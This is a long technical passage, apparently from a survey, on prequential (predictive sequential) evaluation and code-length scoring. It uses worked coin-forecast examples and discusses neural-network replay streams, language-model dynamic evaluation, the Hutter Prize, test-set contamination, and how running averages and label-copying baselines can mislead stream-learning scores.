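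| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/6 | 2.58 | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 2/7 | 1.81 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0 | 3/8 | 1.42 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0 | 4/9 | 1.17 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Total | | | 9.30 | | 5.25 |

A forecaster that treats every item as a fair coin toss loses 1 bit per item, or 8 in total. Laplace's rule loses more because it spends the first half learning to expect ones. The repeat forecaster loses much less than either because its only bad forecast is at the change.

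The next table uses the same four ones and four zeros in the order 10110100. It adds a forecaster that gives the first item a probability of 0.5, then uses Laplace's rule to estimate how often the last outcome repeats instead of assuming 0.8.

| Forecaster | 11110000 | 10110100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Laplace's rule | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| Repeat with probability 0.8 | 5.25 | 13.25 |
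| Repeat with learned probability | 6.81 | 8.39 |

The reordered sequence changes value five times instead of once. The repeat forecaster's loss is 2 bits higher on a change than on a repeat, so its total rises by 8 bits. On the first sequence, the last forecaster's total is 1.56 bits higher than the repeat forecaster's because it has to learn that repeats are common. On the second sequence, it learns that they are rare, and its total is 4.86 bits lower than the repeat forecaster's.

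Reordering the sequence changes the individual losses under Laplace's rule but not their total. The denominators of the eight probabilities are always 2 through 9, and the numerators are 1 through 4 for the ones and 1 through 4 for the zeros. The product is therefore (24 × 24)/362,880, or 1/630, which gives a total loss of log₂ 630, or about 9.30 bits. In general, s ones and f zeros have probability s! × f!/(s + f + 1)! in any order.

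The rule is exchangeable, so it gives all 70 orders of four ones and four zeros the same probability and can't benefit from the long runs in 11110000, even if such runs keep occurring. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) uses a method for scoring class labels that has the same property, because its forecasts depend only on how often each label has occurred.

The repeat forecaster is not exchangeable, so its total shows whether the order of the items carries information it can use. If we shuffled the eight items at random, its total would average 11.25 bits, which is worse than Laplace's rule. It scores 5.25 bits on the original sequence because it uses the order, which a random split would have discarded.

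### Why the total is a code length

The chain rule of probability allows anyone to write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of one-step forecasts:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the log loss of one forecast, so the cumulative log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the whole sequence. For Laplace's rule on 11110000, that probability is 1/630. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that, conversely, any rule for forecasting the next item from the past defines a probability for every complete sequence.

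The same number measures how many bits it takes to transmit the sequence. Suppose four kinds of weather have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A sender can encode them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. The codeword lengths, 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, equal −log₂ of the probabilities. When the probabilities aren't powers of two, the sender can encode the whole sequence at once and round only the total length up to a whole number of bits. Encoding 11110000 this way takes 10 bits with Laplace's rule and 6 with the repeat forecaster.

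The receiver can decode the message by running the same forecaster as the sender. Both have the earlier items, so both calculate the same forecast for the next one. The receiver uses that forecast to decode the item, then updates the forecaster on it. Each forecast must depend only on earlier items, because the receiver can't reproduce a forecast that uses an item it hasn't decoded yet.

For the same reason, a sender who uses the best-fitting model in hindsight must also use extra bits to identify it. The *Tutorial introduction* describes a sender who may use any of nine coins, with probabilities of a 1 from 0.1 to 0.9. If the sender picks the coin that compresses the sequence best, telling the receiver which one it was takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The best coin for 11110000 is the fair one, which takes 8 bits, so the total is 11.17 bits. An evaluator who fits a model to a whole record and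 reports its loss on that record leaves out the equivalent of these extra bits.

### Bayesian and plug-in forecasters

A forecaster that learns needs a way to turn past items into the next forecast. Dawid describes two standard ways to do this with a statistical model, which is a family of distributions with unknown parameters.

A Bayesian forecaster averages the forecasts of all the distributions in the family, weighted by how plausible each is given the data so far. It could start with equal weights on the nine coins. After 1111, the coin with probability 0.9 has 43% of the weight, and the average forecast for another 1 is 79%. When the zeros arrive, weight moves back to the other coins. The total for 11110000 is 9.15 bits, about 2 bits less than the total from picking the best coin in hindsight and adding the bits needed to name it.

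The total log loss of a Bayesian forecaster equals the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the parameter values, weighted by the prior. This follows from the chain rule, because the Bayesian forecasts are the one-step forecasts of that averaged distribution. If the prior is uniform over θ, the probability of a 1, the forecasts follow Laplace's rule, and the marginal likelihood of 11110000 is the integral of θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴ from 0 to 1, or 1/630.

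Statisticians often choose between models by marginal likelihood, which amounts to comparing cumulative log losses. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes this use of the marginal likelihood as a special case of Dawid's approach. A difference in bits converts into a ratio of probabilities. The repeat forecaster beat Laplace's rule by 4.05 bits, so it gave the sequence 16.5 times as much probability. Dawid stresses that this comparison makes sense even if neither model is true. The sequence may not have come from any probability distribution.

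A plug-in forecaster instead picks a single parameter value that suits the past data and forecasts as if it were correct. The obvious choice is the value that makes the past data most probable, which for a coin is the proportion of ones so far. After 0, 0, this gives the next 1 a probability of zero, so the sequence 0, 0, 1 has an infinite log loss. The sequence 11110000 also has an infinite log loss, because its fifth item is given a probability of zero. The usual remedy is to start with imaginary observations. Adding one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0 gives Laplace's rule, so for coins the two kinds of forecaster can make the same forecasts.

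At the start there may be no past data to estimate from. *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* discusses this problem for models of counts, whose best estimate is undefined until the first count above zero. It encodes the first few items with a code unrelated to the model, and calls the start-up problem inherent to plug-in prediction.

If a well-behaved model with k parameters contains the distribution that generated the data, the plug-in forecaster's total log loss after n items exceeds that of the best parameter values in hindsight by about (k/2) log₂ n bits, plus a bounded term. On a sequence of 500 ones and 500 zeros, Laplace's rule has a total loss of 1,004.7 bits, compared with 1,000 for always predicting 1/2. For a model with 20 parameters, the excess is about 100 bits over 1,000 items, so it beats a simpler model only if its better fit saves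 more bits than learning the additional parameters adds. Overfitting therefore raises the total directly, and the evaluator doesn't need to add a separate penalty for complexity.

### What it changes compared with a held-out score

A prequential evaluation sets no data aside, so all eight items in the example contribute to the score, and the forecaster has learned from all eight by the end. With a held-out test, the evaluator has to choose which items to hold out, and the loss depends on that choice. If Laplace's rule trains on the first four items of 11110000 and then stops learning, its loss on the last four is 2.58 bits per item. If it trains on four random items instead, the loss on the other four is 1 bit per item in 36 of the 70 possible splits, 1.33 in 32, and 2.58 in the other two. Prequential scoring requires no split, and its average loss is 1.16 bits per item.

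That average includes forecasts made at every sample size from no data to seven items, whereas a held-out test measures performance at only one sample size. The difference matters when comparing a simple model that learns quickly with a complex one that is better after a thousand items. The prequential total penalizes the complex model for its slow start, which is fair if the user will start with no data but mostly irrelevant if the user already has a thousand items.

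Cross-validation also tests on every item, but it uses later items to predict earlier ones. If item 3 and item 7 are in different folds, each helps to predict the other. Dawid, in *Prequential Analysis*, calls the resulting error indirect substitution bias, and argues that avoiding it makes prequential scoring more reliable even for data with no natural order. In a prequential evaluation, item 3 helps to predict item 7, but not the reverse. The differences between each loss and its expected value given the past are therefore uncorrelated, which makes a margin of error easier to calculate.

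The main practical obstacle is computation. Dawid notes that a plug-in forecaster has to re-estimate its parameters after every observation. This takes very little computation for a model of coin flips but a lot for a neural network.

### The starting point and the order

Prequential scoring doesn't require choosing a train-test split, but the total loss still depends on the forecaster's starting assumptions. The table shows a coin forecaster's total loss when it starts with different numbers of imaginary ones and zeros.

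| Imaginary ones and zeros | 11110000 | 11111111 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 9.87 | 2.35 |
| One of each (Laplace's rule) | 9.30 | 3.17 |
| Ten of each | 8.25 | 6.51 |

All three rows use the same model, a coin with an unknown bias. Starting with ten of each is a fairly strong prior belief that the coin is close to fair, so that row does best on the balanced sequence and worst on the other. On eight items, the starting point can matter more than the difference between two models.

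The choice of starting counts matters much less on a long record. If the data come from a fair coin, the total advantage of starting with ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails over Laplace's rule levels off at about 1.8 bits, which is negligible over 10,000 items. The guarantee applies to data from a coin with a fixed bias. If the bias changes, the twenty imaginary observations are soon outnumbered, but thousands of real ones from before the change keep pulling the forecast towards the old value.

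Some evaluators let every forecaster learn from an initial stretch of data before scoring begins, so the starting point has less influence, but they then have to choose the length of that stretch. On the sequence 11110000, Laplace's rule has a total log loss 1.30 bits higher than the fair coin's if scoring starts with the first item and 2.98 bits higher if it starts with the fifth.

Some data, such as the entries in a dictionary, have no order in time. To score a forecaster prequentially on such data, the evaluator has to choose an order, and different orders can give different totals. Across the 70 orders of four ones and four zeros, the repeat forecaster's total ranges from 5.25 to 17.25 bits.

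Using an exchangeable model keeps the score from depending on the order of the cases for simple sequences like these, but not always when the model predicts one variable from others. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* discusses a score of this kind that depends on the order. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* reports that Jorma Rissanen, who developed the minimum description length approach to choosing models, proposed using whichever order gives the shortest code.

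For the repeat forecaster, Rissanen's proposal would mean sorting the data so that all the ones come first, which would give the forecaster credit for a pattern the sorting created. Averaging the total over several random orders is safer, though it takes one run per order. The repeat forecaster's average would be close to 11.25 bits, which correctly puts it behind Laplace's rule on data whose order means nothing.

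## Prequential scoring of neural networks

Laplace's rule learns from an item by adding 1 to a count, whereas a neural network adjusts thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, in many small steps, usually over several passes through the data. Retraining a network from scratch before every item in a sequence of 100,000 would take 100,000 training runs, each on 50,000 items on average. That is 50,000 times the work of training once on the whole sequence, so evaluators approximate this procedure.

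Under these approximations, each forecast still depends only on earlier items, as the prequential protocol requires, so the total log loss is still a code length. A crude approximation usually makes the code longer, but it never scores a network on items it has already learned from.

### Training in blocks or with replay

For years, according to Bornschein and colleagues, the usual approximation was rolling-origin evaluation with a growing window and only a few cut-offs, training a new network from scratch at each one. If each cut-off is twice as far along as the last, the training sets together contain fewer items than the whole sequence, so retraining takes little computation. But the network falls out of date within each block. For example, if Laplace's rule updates only after items 1, 2 and 4 of 11110000, it gives each of the four zeros a probability of 1/6, and its total is 12.75 bits,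 compared with 9.30 when it updates after every item. More frequent cut-offs would shorten the code but require more training.

To save computation, the evaluator can continue training the same network on the larger data set at each cut-off, which is called fine-tuning. However, a network trained first on part of the data and then on all of it often predicts new cases less well than one trained on all of it from the start. This happens even when both parts come from the same distribution, and nobody fully understands why.

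In online training, the network learns from each small batch of items as soon as the evaluator has scored it. Networks don't learn well from seeing each item only once, so the network also revisits old items, which is called replay. Replay from a store in working memory is fast, but large data sets don't fit there. Bornschein and colleagues found that limiting the size of the store made the code noticeably longer.

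### Replay streams

Their solution leaves the data on disk in the original order, with a number of pointers, K, moving through it. Reading a file from front to back is quick, unlike jumping around in it. For each new item (in practice, each small batch), the algorithm does the following:

1. It scores the network's forecast and adds the log loss to the total.
2. It adjusts a single number that makes all forecasts more or less confident, depending on how the last one turned out.
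3. It trains the network on the new item.
4. For each pointer, it reads one old item, trains the network on it, and moves the pointer one place forward. With a small probability, it then sends the pointer back to the start.

The forecasts come from a running average of the network's recent weights, because the latest weights fluctuate from step to step.

If the reset probability at step t is 1/t, every past item is equally likely to be replayed. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to be at any of the first nine items. It moves forward one place, then returns to the start with probability 1/10. It is now at item 1 with probability 1/10, and at each of items 2 to 10 with probability 9/10 × 1/9, which is also 1/10.

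Early items still get more replays in total, because they have been available for longer. With 25 pointers and 100,000 items, the first item gets about 300 replays, the one in the middle about 17, and the last few hardly any. Between resets, a pointer stays the same distance behind the newest item, so less frequent resets favour recent data. Resetting less often helped on CLOC, a date-ordered sequence of 37 million photos in which the network predicts where each was taken.

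Bornschein and colleagues compared the approximations on four image collections, with up to 250 random combinations of settings for each method. Online training with replay gave the shortest codes for almost any amount of computation, except on CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of object. There, retraining from scratch in blocks gave shorter codes when computation was plentiful. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the shortest code with replay took 22,100 nats. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had reported 31,400 nats in 2018 for a similar network trained in blocks, and guessing uniformly among the ten labels would take 115,000 nats.

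### The coloured digits

A prequential total can distinguish models that a held-out score can't. Bornschein and colleagues showed this with 100,000 images, each made by overlaying three random MNIST digits, one red, one green and one blue. The label was always the red digit. They trained one network on the red channel alone, one on red and green, and one on all three.

When the three networks were trained in the ordinary way and scored on held-out images, the results gave no clear reason to prefer any of them, because after so many examples all three had learned to ignore the irrelevant digits. The prequential code for the red-only network, however, was about 300 nats shorter than for either of the others. The networks with extra channels built up this excess during roughly the first 2,000 images, while they were still learning which digit mattered. After that, all three code lengths grew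 at almost the same rate. The ranking was the same with two other types of network.

If we treat the code lengths as marginal likelihoods and give the three models equal prior probability, the odds in favour of the red-only model are about e³⁰⁰ to 1. These odds should not be taken literally, since each code length depends on how the network was trained as well as on the network itself, but the ranking is hard to dismiss. The researchers picked the best of 50 combinations of settings for each model, but encoding that choice would add only 3.9 nats to each code length.

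The held-out scores did not show the difference because they were measured only after the networks had trained on 100,000 images. Scores for networks trained on 500 or 1,000 images would probably have shown it. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove that if the items are exchangeable, the expected loss of each prequential forecast equals the expected held-out loss of a model trained on the same number of items. The prequential total therefore adds up the learning curve, which shows how the held-out loss falls as the training set grows.

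Adding up the losses along each curve can hide that the curves cross. Chlon and Huang predicted the air pressure on a wing section in two ways, by looking up similar designs among a set of examples and by training a small neural network on the same examples. Lookup was better with a few designs, but by 128 designs the network had overtaken it, with a loss of 2.34 bits per pressure value against 3.65 for lookup. Someone who has 128 designs should compare the losses at that size rather than the totals.

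Similarly, the 300 nats in the digits experiment matter to someone with a few hundred images, or to a researcher who wants to know which inputs determine the label, but they matter little to a user who already has 100,000 images.

### A weaker network at the end

Online training often produces a worse final network than ordinary training does. The table compares the networks' performance on the standard test sets. Bornschein and colleagues ran both kinds of training with the same range of settings.

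| Data and network | Test error, replay | Test error, ordinary | Test loss (nats), replay | Test loss (nats), ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MnistNet | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG++ | 5.8% | 6.9% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG++ | 32.0% | 28.1% | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 28.2% | 26.6% | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 31.7% | 28.1% | 1.40 | 1.22 |

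The gap would probably be wider against the best ordinary training, which reduces the step size towards the end. The comparison left out this reduction, and it is not obvious how to apply it when new data keep arriving. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the gap has the same cause as the problem with fine-tuning in blocks, and they know of no reliable remedy.

An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the model with the shortest prequential code and then retraining it from scratch on all the data. But that model isn't always the best one after ordinary training. DeiT-S, a Transformer, had the longest code of the five networks tested on ImageNet, at 2.73 million nats against 2.21 million for ResNet-50, yet it made slightly fewer errors than ResNet-50 after ordinary training.

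### Scoring language models that keep learning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text, a step called pretraining. Someone who then uses it on a long document can either freeze its weights or let it keep learning.

In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) joined 100 old books into a sequence of 11.8 million tokens and used it to compare a frozen model with one that kept learning. The frozen model's total loss was 26.73 million nats. Learning from each passage after predicting it reduced the total to 26.38 million, and also resetting the weights at the start of each book reduced it to 26.20 million. Without the reset, the learning model often did worse than the frozen one at the start of a new book, because it had adapted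 to the previous book.

Prequential scoring also helps choose how to fine-tune a language model on few examples. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tried 15 combinations of step size and number of passes on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, most with 150 training examples. For each combination, the model answered every example before training on it, and they kept the combination with the best average accuracy. No example had to be set aside for validation, and the run that produced the score also produced the trained model.

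They reserved another 100 examples per task to check the results. With ordinary fine-tuning of the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, choosing settings prequentially for each task gave 69.7% accuracy. Using the single best combination for all tasks gave 60.2%, even though they had picked it using the test data. Shuffled training with its own best single combination reached 68.1%, which is within the margin of error of the prequential choice. The settings made little difference to a second method, which also puts a few solved examples in the model's prompt. Its accuracies were 78.7%, 77.7% and 78.7%, in the same order.

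Plotting accuracy on 100 test examples at six training sizes requires generating 600 answers for each combination, while the prequential score requires 150.

### Measuring what a model learned

Fine-tuning may teach a model something new or only bring out an ability it already had, and the two cases can look the same in a test score. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes to measure what the model gained from its training data as the prequential code length of the n training labels minus n times the finished model's average loss on a held-out test set.

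Suppose the labels are binary, the prequential code for 100 training labels takes 60 bits, and the trained model's test loss is 0.1 bits per label. At that loss, 100 labels would take 10 bits, so the excess is 50 bits. If the labels were coin tosses, a sensible model's prequential code would take about 100 bits and its test loss would be 1 bit per label, so the excess would be about zero, however long the training lasted.

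How the excess grows with the number of examples may help to distinguish a model that is acquiring an ability from one that already has it. When a model is acquiring an ability that requires several separate concepts, Donoway and colleagues expect each new example to add more to the excess until the examples have covered them all. They do not expect this pattern when the model already has the ability. They also recommend scoring only the answer itself, because models quickly learn the format of an answer, which can look like learning the task.

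The measure needs a held-out test set from the same distribution as the training data, so it relies on an assumption that prequential scoring avoids. If the data are changing, the excess reflects both what the model learned and how much the data changed. It also depends on the training method. For example, larger training steps may produce a better final model but worse early forecasts.

### The Hutter Prize

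Marcus Hutter, one of the inventors of replay streams, had already started a contest scored by code length in 2006. Contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of Wikipedia, and the score is the size of the compressed file plus the program that unpacks it. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte of text, in September 2024. An entry that improves on the record by x% wins x% of €500,000, with a minimum improvement of 1%. The program may use at most 10 GB of memory and run for at most about 50 hours.

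In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter explains why the contest has no training and test sets. Test text can be so similar to the training text that storing one reveals the other. Contestants who tune their programs on the test score gradually build information about the test set into the programs. A contestant could also hide the test set in the program. Even if the organisers kept the test set secret, nobody could be sure it hadn't leaked. Any test set taken from a public source would already be in the training data of a large network trained on the whole internet.

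Counting the size of the program deals with all of these. A program that stores part of the text makes the compressed file smaller but itself larger by about as much. For the same reason, contestants can include pretrained weights as long as the weights save more space than they take up. *cmix-obias*, a later submission, contains 23,002 bytes of them.

A large network can avoid most of the bytes needed to send its weights by learning as it compresses. The unpacking program repeats the training and arrives at the same weights, so it needs to contain only the code for the network and its training. *tufazip* (He, 2026) did this with a 163-million-weight Transformer, starting from a smaller network that takes up 4.33 MB. The total, including those starting weights, was 105,388,353 bytes, whereas the final weights alone would have taken 326 MB at two bytes each. The total beats the prize record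 on the same file but doesn't qualify for the prize. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that compressing or unpacking the file takes two high-end Nvidia chips about a week.

### Gwern's objection to the size rule

Gwern argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) that the rule that prevents cheating also excludes the large pretrained models on which modern AI depends. If one model is 1 TB larger than another and saves 0.01 bits (0.00125 bytes) per byte of text, it makes up for its extra size only after about 800 TB of text. On enwik9, it would save 1.25 MB. No model larger than the current record of about 111 MB could win, even if it predicted every byte perfectly. Gwern says that after 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI research.

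The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to weights that come with the program. A network that learns as it compresses, like He's, is constrained by the limit on time and memory. Relaxing that limit would allow larger networks without weakening the protection against stored text, although a network that starts almost from nothing can learn only a limited amount from one gigabyte.

A contest that also admits pretrained models needs some other protection against stored answers. Gwern proposes scoring the models on text written after they are submitted.

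### Is prequential scoring immune to contamination?

Contamination means that a model's training data contain items from the test set, or close copies of them. Bornschein and colleagues argue that contamination is "no problem" for prequential scoring, because the model has to predict each item the first time it appears, and a model that only memorises fails to do this.

We can check this on Hutter's example of a shuffled data set with three copies of every item. Suppose the items are photos, each with one of ten equally common labels. A memoriser recognises every repeat but must guess the label of a new photo, so it loses log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on each new one. A second model can't recognise repeats but has learned something general about the labels, and it loses 1 bit on every photo.

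On a random 10% test set, the memoriser loses only about 0.03 bits per photo and looks far better than the general model. With prequential scoring, the memoriser loses 3.32 bits on a third of the photos, an average of 1.11 bits per photo overall, so the general model scores better.

The margin is small, however. With four copies of each photo, the memoriser's average falls to 0.83 bits and it wins. This is the right result if the stream will keep repeating photos at the same rate, but not if all future photos will be new. Prequential scoring therefore greatly reduces the effect of duplicates but does not remove it. If the copies are exact, the evaluator can also report the average loss on first appearances alone.

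The argument assumes that the model has not been trained on an item before it first appears in the sequence. This is true of a network that starts with random weights, but it may be false for a pretrained one. In the extreme case, a model whose weights store the entire sequence would predict every item almost perfectly and have a code length close to zero. This code length would be misleading because it omits the bits needed to send the weights to the receiver, whereas the Hutter Prize counts those bits.

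Contamination matters less when an evaluator compares versions of the same pretrained model. The reasoning tasks in the fine-tuning experiment came out two years before Gemma 2, so the model may well have seen them in pretraining. But all 15 combinations of settings started from the same weights, so any advantage was probably similar for each. Comparing two pretrained models is much riskier, since one may have seen the sequence and the other not. An evaluator who doesn't know what was in the pretraining data can limit the sequence to items created after the weights were fixed.

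The designers of a network that starts with random weights may still have seen the data. The enwik9 file has been public for years, and contestants build on each other's programs. In the lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries are overfitted to the file, and notes that systems often exploit its formatting codes and the conventions of English Wikipedia. Any such trick adds to the size of the program, which counts toward the total, so the total is still an accurate code length for this file. However, it may be a poor guide to how well the same program would compress another text. An evaluator can measure that by running the program unchanged on text its designers never used.

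## How a running score can mislead

Prequential scoring gives a loss for every item, and evaluators usually report the running average of these losses. That average can mislead even if every forecast used only earlier items, and a careless evaluation may break that condition when labels arrive late.

### Early errors that stay in the average

Suppose an untrained model gets 50% of its first 1,000 items wrong and 10% of the rest. After 10,000 items it has made 1,400 mistakes, so its running error is 14%. After 100,000 items the running error is still 10.4%. Someone who wants to use the trained model needs its current error rate, which is 10%.

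Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, recommend forgetting old losses, and they describe two ways to do it. A sliding window averages only the last w losses. If e(i) is the loss on item i, the score is

P(i) = (e(i − w + 1) + … + e(i)) / w

A fading factor α, a number slightly below 1, shrinks the weight of every past loss at each step. The evaluator keeps a faded sum of the losses, S, and a faded count of the items, N, both starting at zero:

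S(i) = e(i) + α × S(i − 1)

N(i) = 1 + α × N(i − 1)

P(i) = S(i) / N(i)

With α = 0.999, N levels off at 1/(1 − α), or 1,000. A loss from 1,000 items ago has 37% of the weight of the newest one, and a loss from 5,000 items ago has 0.7%. The table shows the example model's expected scores.

| Items so far | Running average | Window of 1,000 | Fading factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30% | 10% | 21% |
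| 5,000 | 18% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 10% | 10% |

With a sliding window, the evaluator has to store the last w losses to subtract each one as it leaves. The score also jumps when a cluster of errors leaves the window, even though the model hasn't changed. A faded score requires only two stored numbers and moves smoothly, but old errors never quite disappear from it.

Both scores are noisier than the full average. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show that if the losses are independent, a faded score is as precise as a plain average of (1 + α)/(1 − α) losses. Malialis, Panayiotou and Polycarpou (2020), in *Online Learning with Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments*, use α = 0.99, which is equivalent to averaging 199 losses. With that many losses, an error rate of 10% would have a margin of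 about ±4 points.

Neighbouring losses are often alike, which widens the margin. Prati and de Faria measured this for a frozen classifier, using α = 0.98. If the losses were independent, the faded error would be as precise as an average of 99 of them. On a stream of airline records, it was about as precise as an average of 95. On Elec2, a stream of electricity-market records, it was only as precise as an average of 11, although part of that difference may come from real changes in the error rate.

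A running score can also mislead when outcomes are rare, because a window may contain none of them. One data set used by Malialis and colleagues has 492 frauds among 284,807 card transactions. If frauds arrive independently, a window of 1,000 transactions contains none 18% of the time, and the share of frauds that the model caught is then 0/0. Some software reports this as zero, which looks like a sudden failure. A window of about 1,730 transactions would reduce the chance to 5%. Rare events often come in bursts, however, and bursts can leave even a common class out of a window. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, each of two classes made up about 8% of the items, yet a window of 60 contained no example of a given class 58% of the time. With independent arrivals, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Prati and de Faria suggest leaving such a class out of the average and reporting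 how many classes the score covers.

Choosing w or α involves the same trade-off between noise and outdated losses as choosing a validation window. A windowed or faded log loss is no longer a code length, so an evaluator who wants to compare models over the whole sequence should also keep the total log loss.

### Collapses that don't show in the average

Suppose predictor A has a steady error rate of 10% over 10,000 items. Predictor B has an error rate of 8% until the data change at item 6,000. It then gets half of the next 500 items wrong before returning to 8%. A makes 1,000 mistakes and B makes 1,010, so their average error rates are 10.0% and 10.1%. A reader who sees only these averages can't tell that B is better on most items but much worse just after the change.

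A plot of regret over time shows the difference. Regret is a predictor's cumulative loss minus that of a chosen comparator on the same sequence. The table shows B's regret relative to A.

| Item | B's regret |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | −120 |
| 6,500 | +80 |
| 10,000 | +10 |

On a graph, the line falls steadily, jumps by 200 mistakes, and falls again. The slope shows which predictor is doing better at that point, whatever happened earlier. B needs 10,000 calm items to make up for one such change, so it is the better choice only if changes happen less than once every 10,000 items. Bornschein and colleagues used a plot like this to see when the networks with irrelevant channels fell behind in the coloured-digits experiment.

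A regret plot doesn't show a collapse that hits both predictors equally, so the evaluator should also plot the windowed or faded loss. For example, *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl, 2026) tests models that predict which students at a South African university won't use its online course system the following week. The paper reports average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every student who goes inactive above every student who doesn't. Random ranking scores about the share of students who go inactive, here 0.38. Three models scored between 0.665 and 0.679 over all 49,329 test predictions, but only between 0.36 and 0.41 on the 1,478 predictions in the week beginning 2 April 2018. Some of the fall may be due to a smaller share of students going inactive that week, which lowers average precision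 even if the model is as good as before.

Automatic alarms based on a running average can also come late or not at all. Gama and colleagues generated four kinds of artificial stream, each with an abrupt change after at least 32,000 items, and ran two types of decision tree on them. They used a standard test to detect a rise in the error. Applied to the running average, the test missed the change in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, it raised the alarm about 19,700 items after the change, compared with about 840 items for a faded error with α = 0.997. When the error was computed with windows or fading factors, the test detected the change in all eight combinations, except in a few runs of one combination, and raised no false alarms. Longer windows and larger fading factors delayed the alarms.

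### Copying recent labels

CLOC, the photo sequence from the experiments with replay streams, originally had about 39 million Flickr photos, each labeled with one of about 700 places. Photos from the same place tend to arrive together, presumably because people upload several at once. A predictor can therefore do fairly well by repeating recent labels, without using the photos.

Bornschein and colleagues measured this in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, using the 37 million photos they could still obtain. The table shows the average accuracy for their results and the earlier ones they list. "Both" means the model could use the new photo together with recent photos and their labels.

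| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the last label | 12% |
| Transformer, recent labels only | 18% |
| Transformer, new photo only | 19% |
| Experience replay (2021) | 20% |
| Lookup of similar photos (2023) | 26% |
| Kalman filter (2023) | 37% |
| Replay streams (2022) | 38% |
| Transformer, both, trained from scratch | 67% |
| Transformer, both, best pretrained image features | 70% |

A model that never saw a photo reached 18%, so the 20% for experience replay does not by itself show that the network had learned to recognise places. The comparison is not exact, because the original CLOC experiments used a version of the task with some of the short-term repetition removed. Still, anyone who reports a score on such a sequence should also report the score of a predictor that sees only the labels.

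Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues argue in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) that accuracy on the next item is an unreliable measure of how well a model adapts. On CLOC, guessing the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time. On CGLM, a sequence of 460,000 photos of 10,788 landmarks, repeating the last label was right 50% of the time.

They built OverAdapt to show that neural networks can exploit this too. It starts from a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images, freezes all but the last layer, and trains that layer only on the newest photos. OverAdapt was right on 82% of the next landmark photos and 27% of the next CLOC photos. But the final network was right on only 5% and 1% of held-out photos from the whole period. A network trained on randomly chosen old photos was right on only 34% and 14% of the next photos, but on 42% and 18% of the held-out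 ones.

The paper proposes near-future accuracy instead. After each training step, the evaluator skips the next S photos and scores the model on the one after them. S is the smallest shift at which guessing from recent labels alone does no better than guessing at random. It is 256 photos on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. By this measure, OverAdapt lost about 70 points on CGLM and fell well behind training on random old photos, whose score hardly changed. The best of five published methods reached 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC.

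One could reply that using recent labels is a legitimate way to predict. If a photo from Paris usually follows another photo from Paris, a forecaster should use that fact, just as a weather forecaster should know that wet days often follow wet days. Hammoud and colleagues call these correlations spurious, but they are a real property of the sequence, and a model that finds them deserves a better prequential score.

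Bornschein and colleagues' results support this reply. With image features from a standard pretrained network, the transformer that used both sources was right 59% of the time, compared with 18% and 19% for each source alone. Copying can't explain most of that accuracy. The model probably matches the new photo to similar recent ones and uses their labels, which requires it to recognize something about what the images show.

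The reply holds only if recent labels will be available when the model is in use. Near-future accuracy with a shift of S is the accuracy of a system whose labels arrive S photos late. If a site's users tag nearly every photo as they upload it, the shift can be zero, and OverAdapt's 27% on CLOC is a fair score. If people tag the photos later from a backlog, S should be the length of the backlog. Hammoud and colleagues choose S by finding where the correlation disappears, which is a good way to test whether a model has learned about places, but it doesn't match the delay in any particular application.

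### Labels that arrive late

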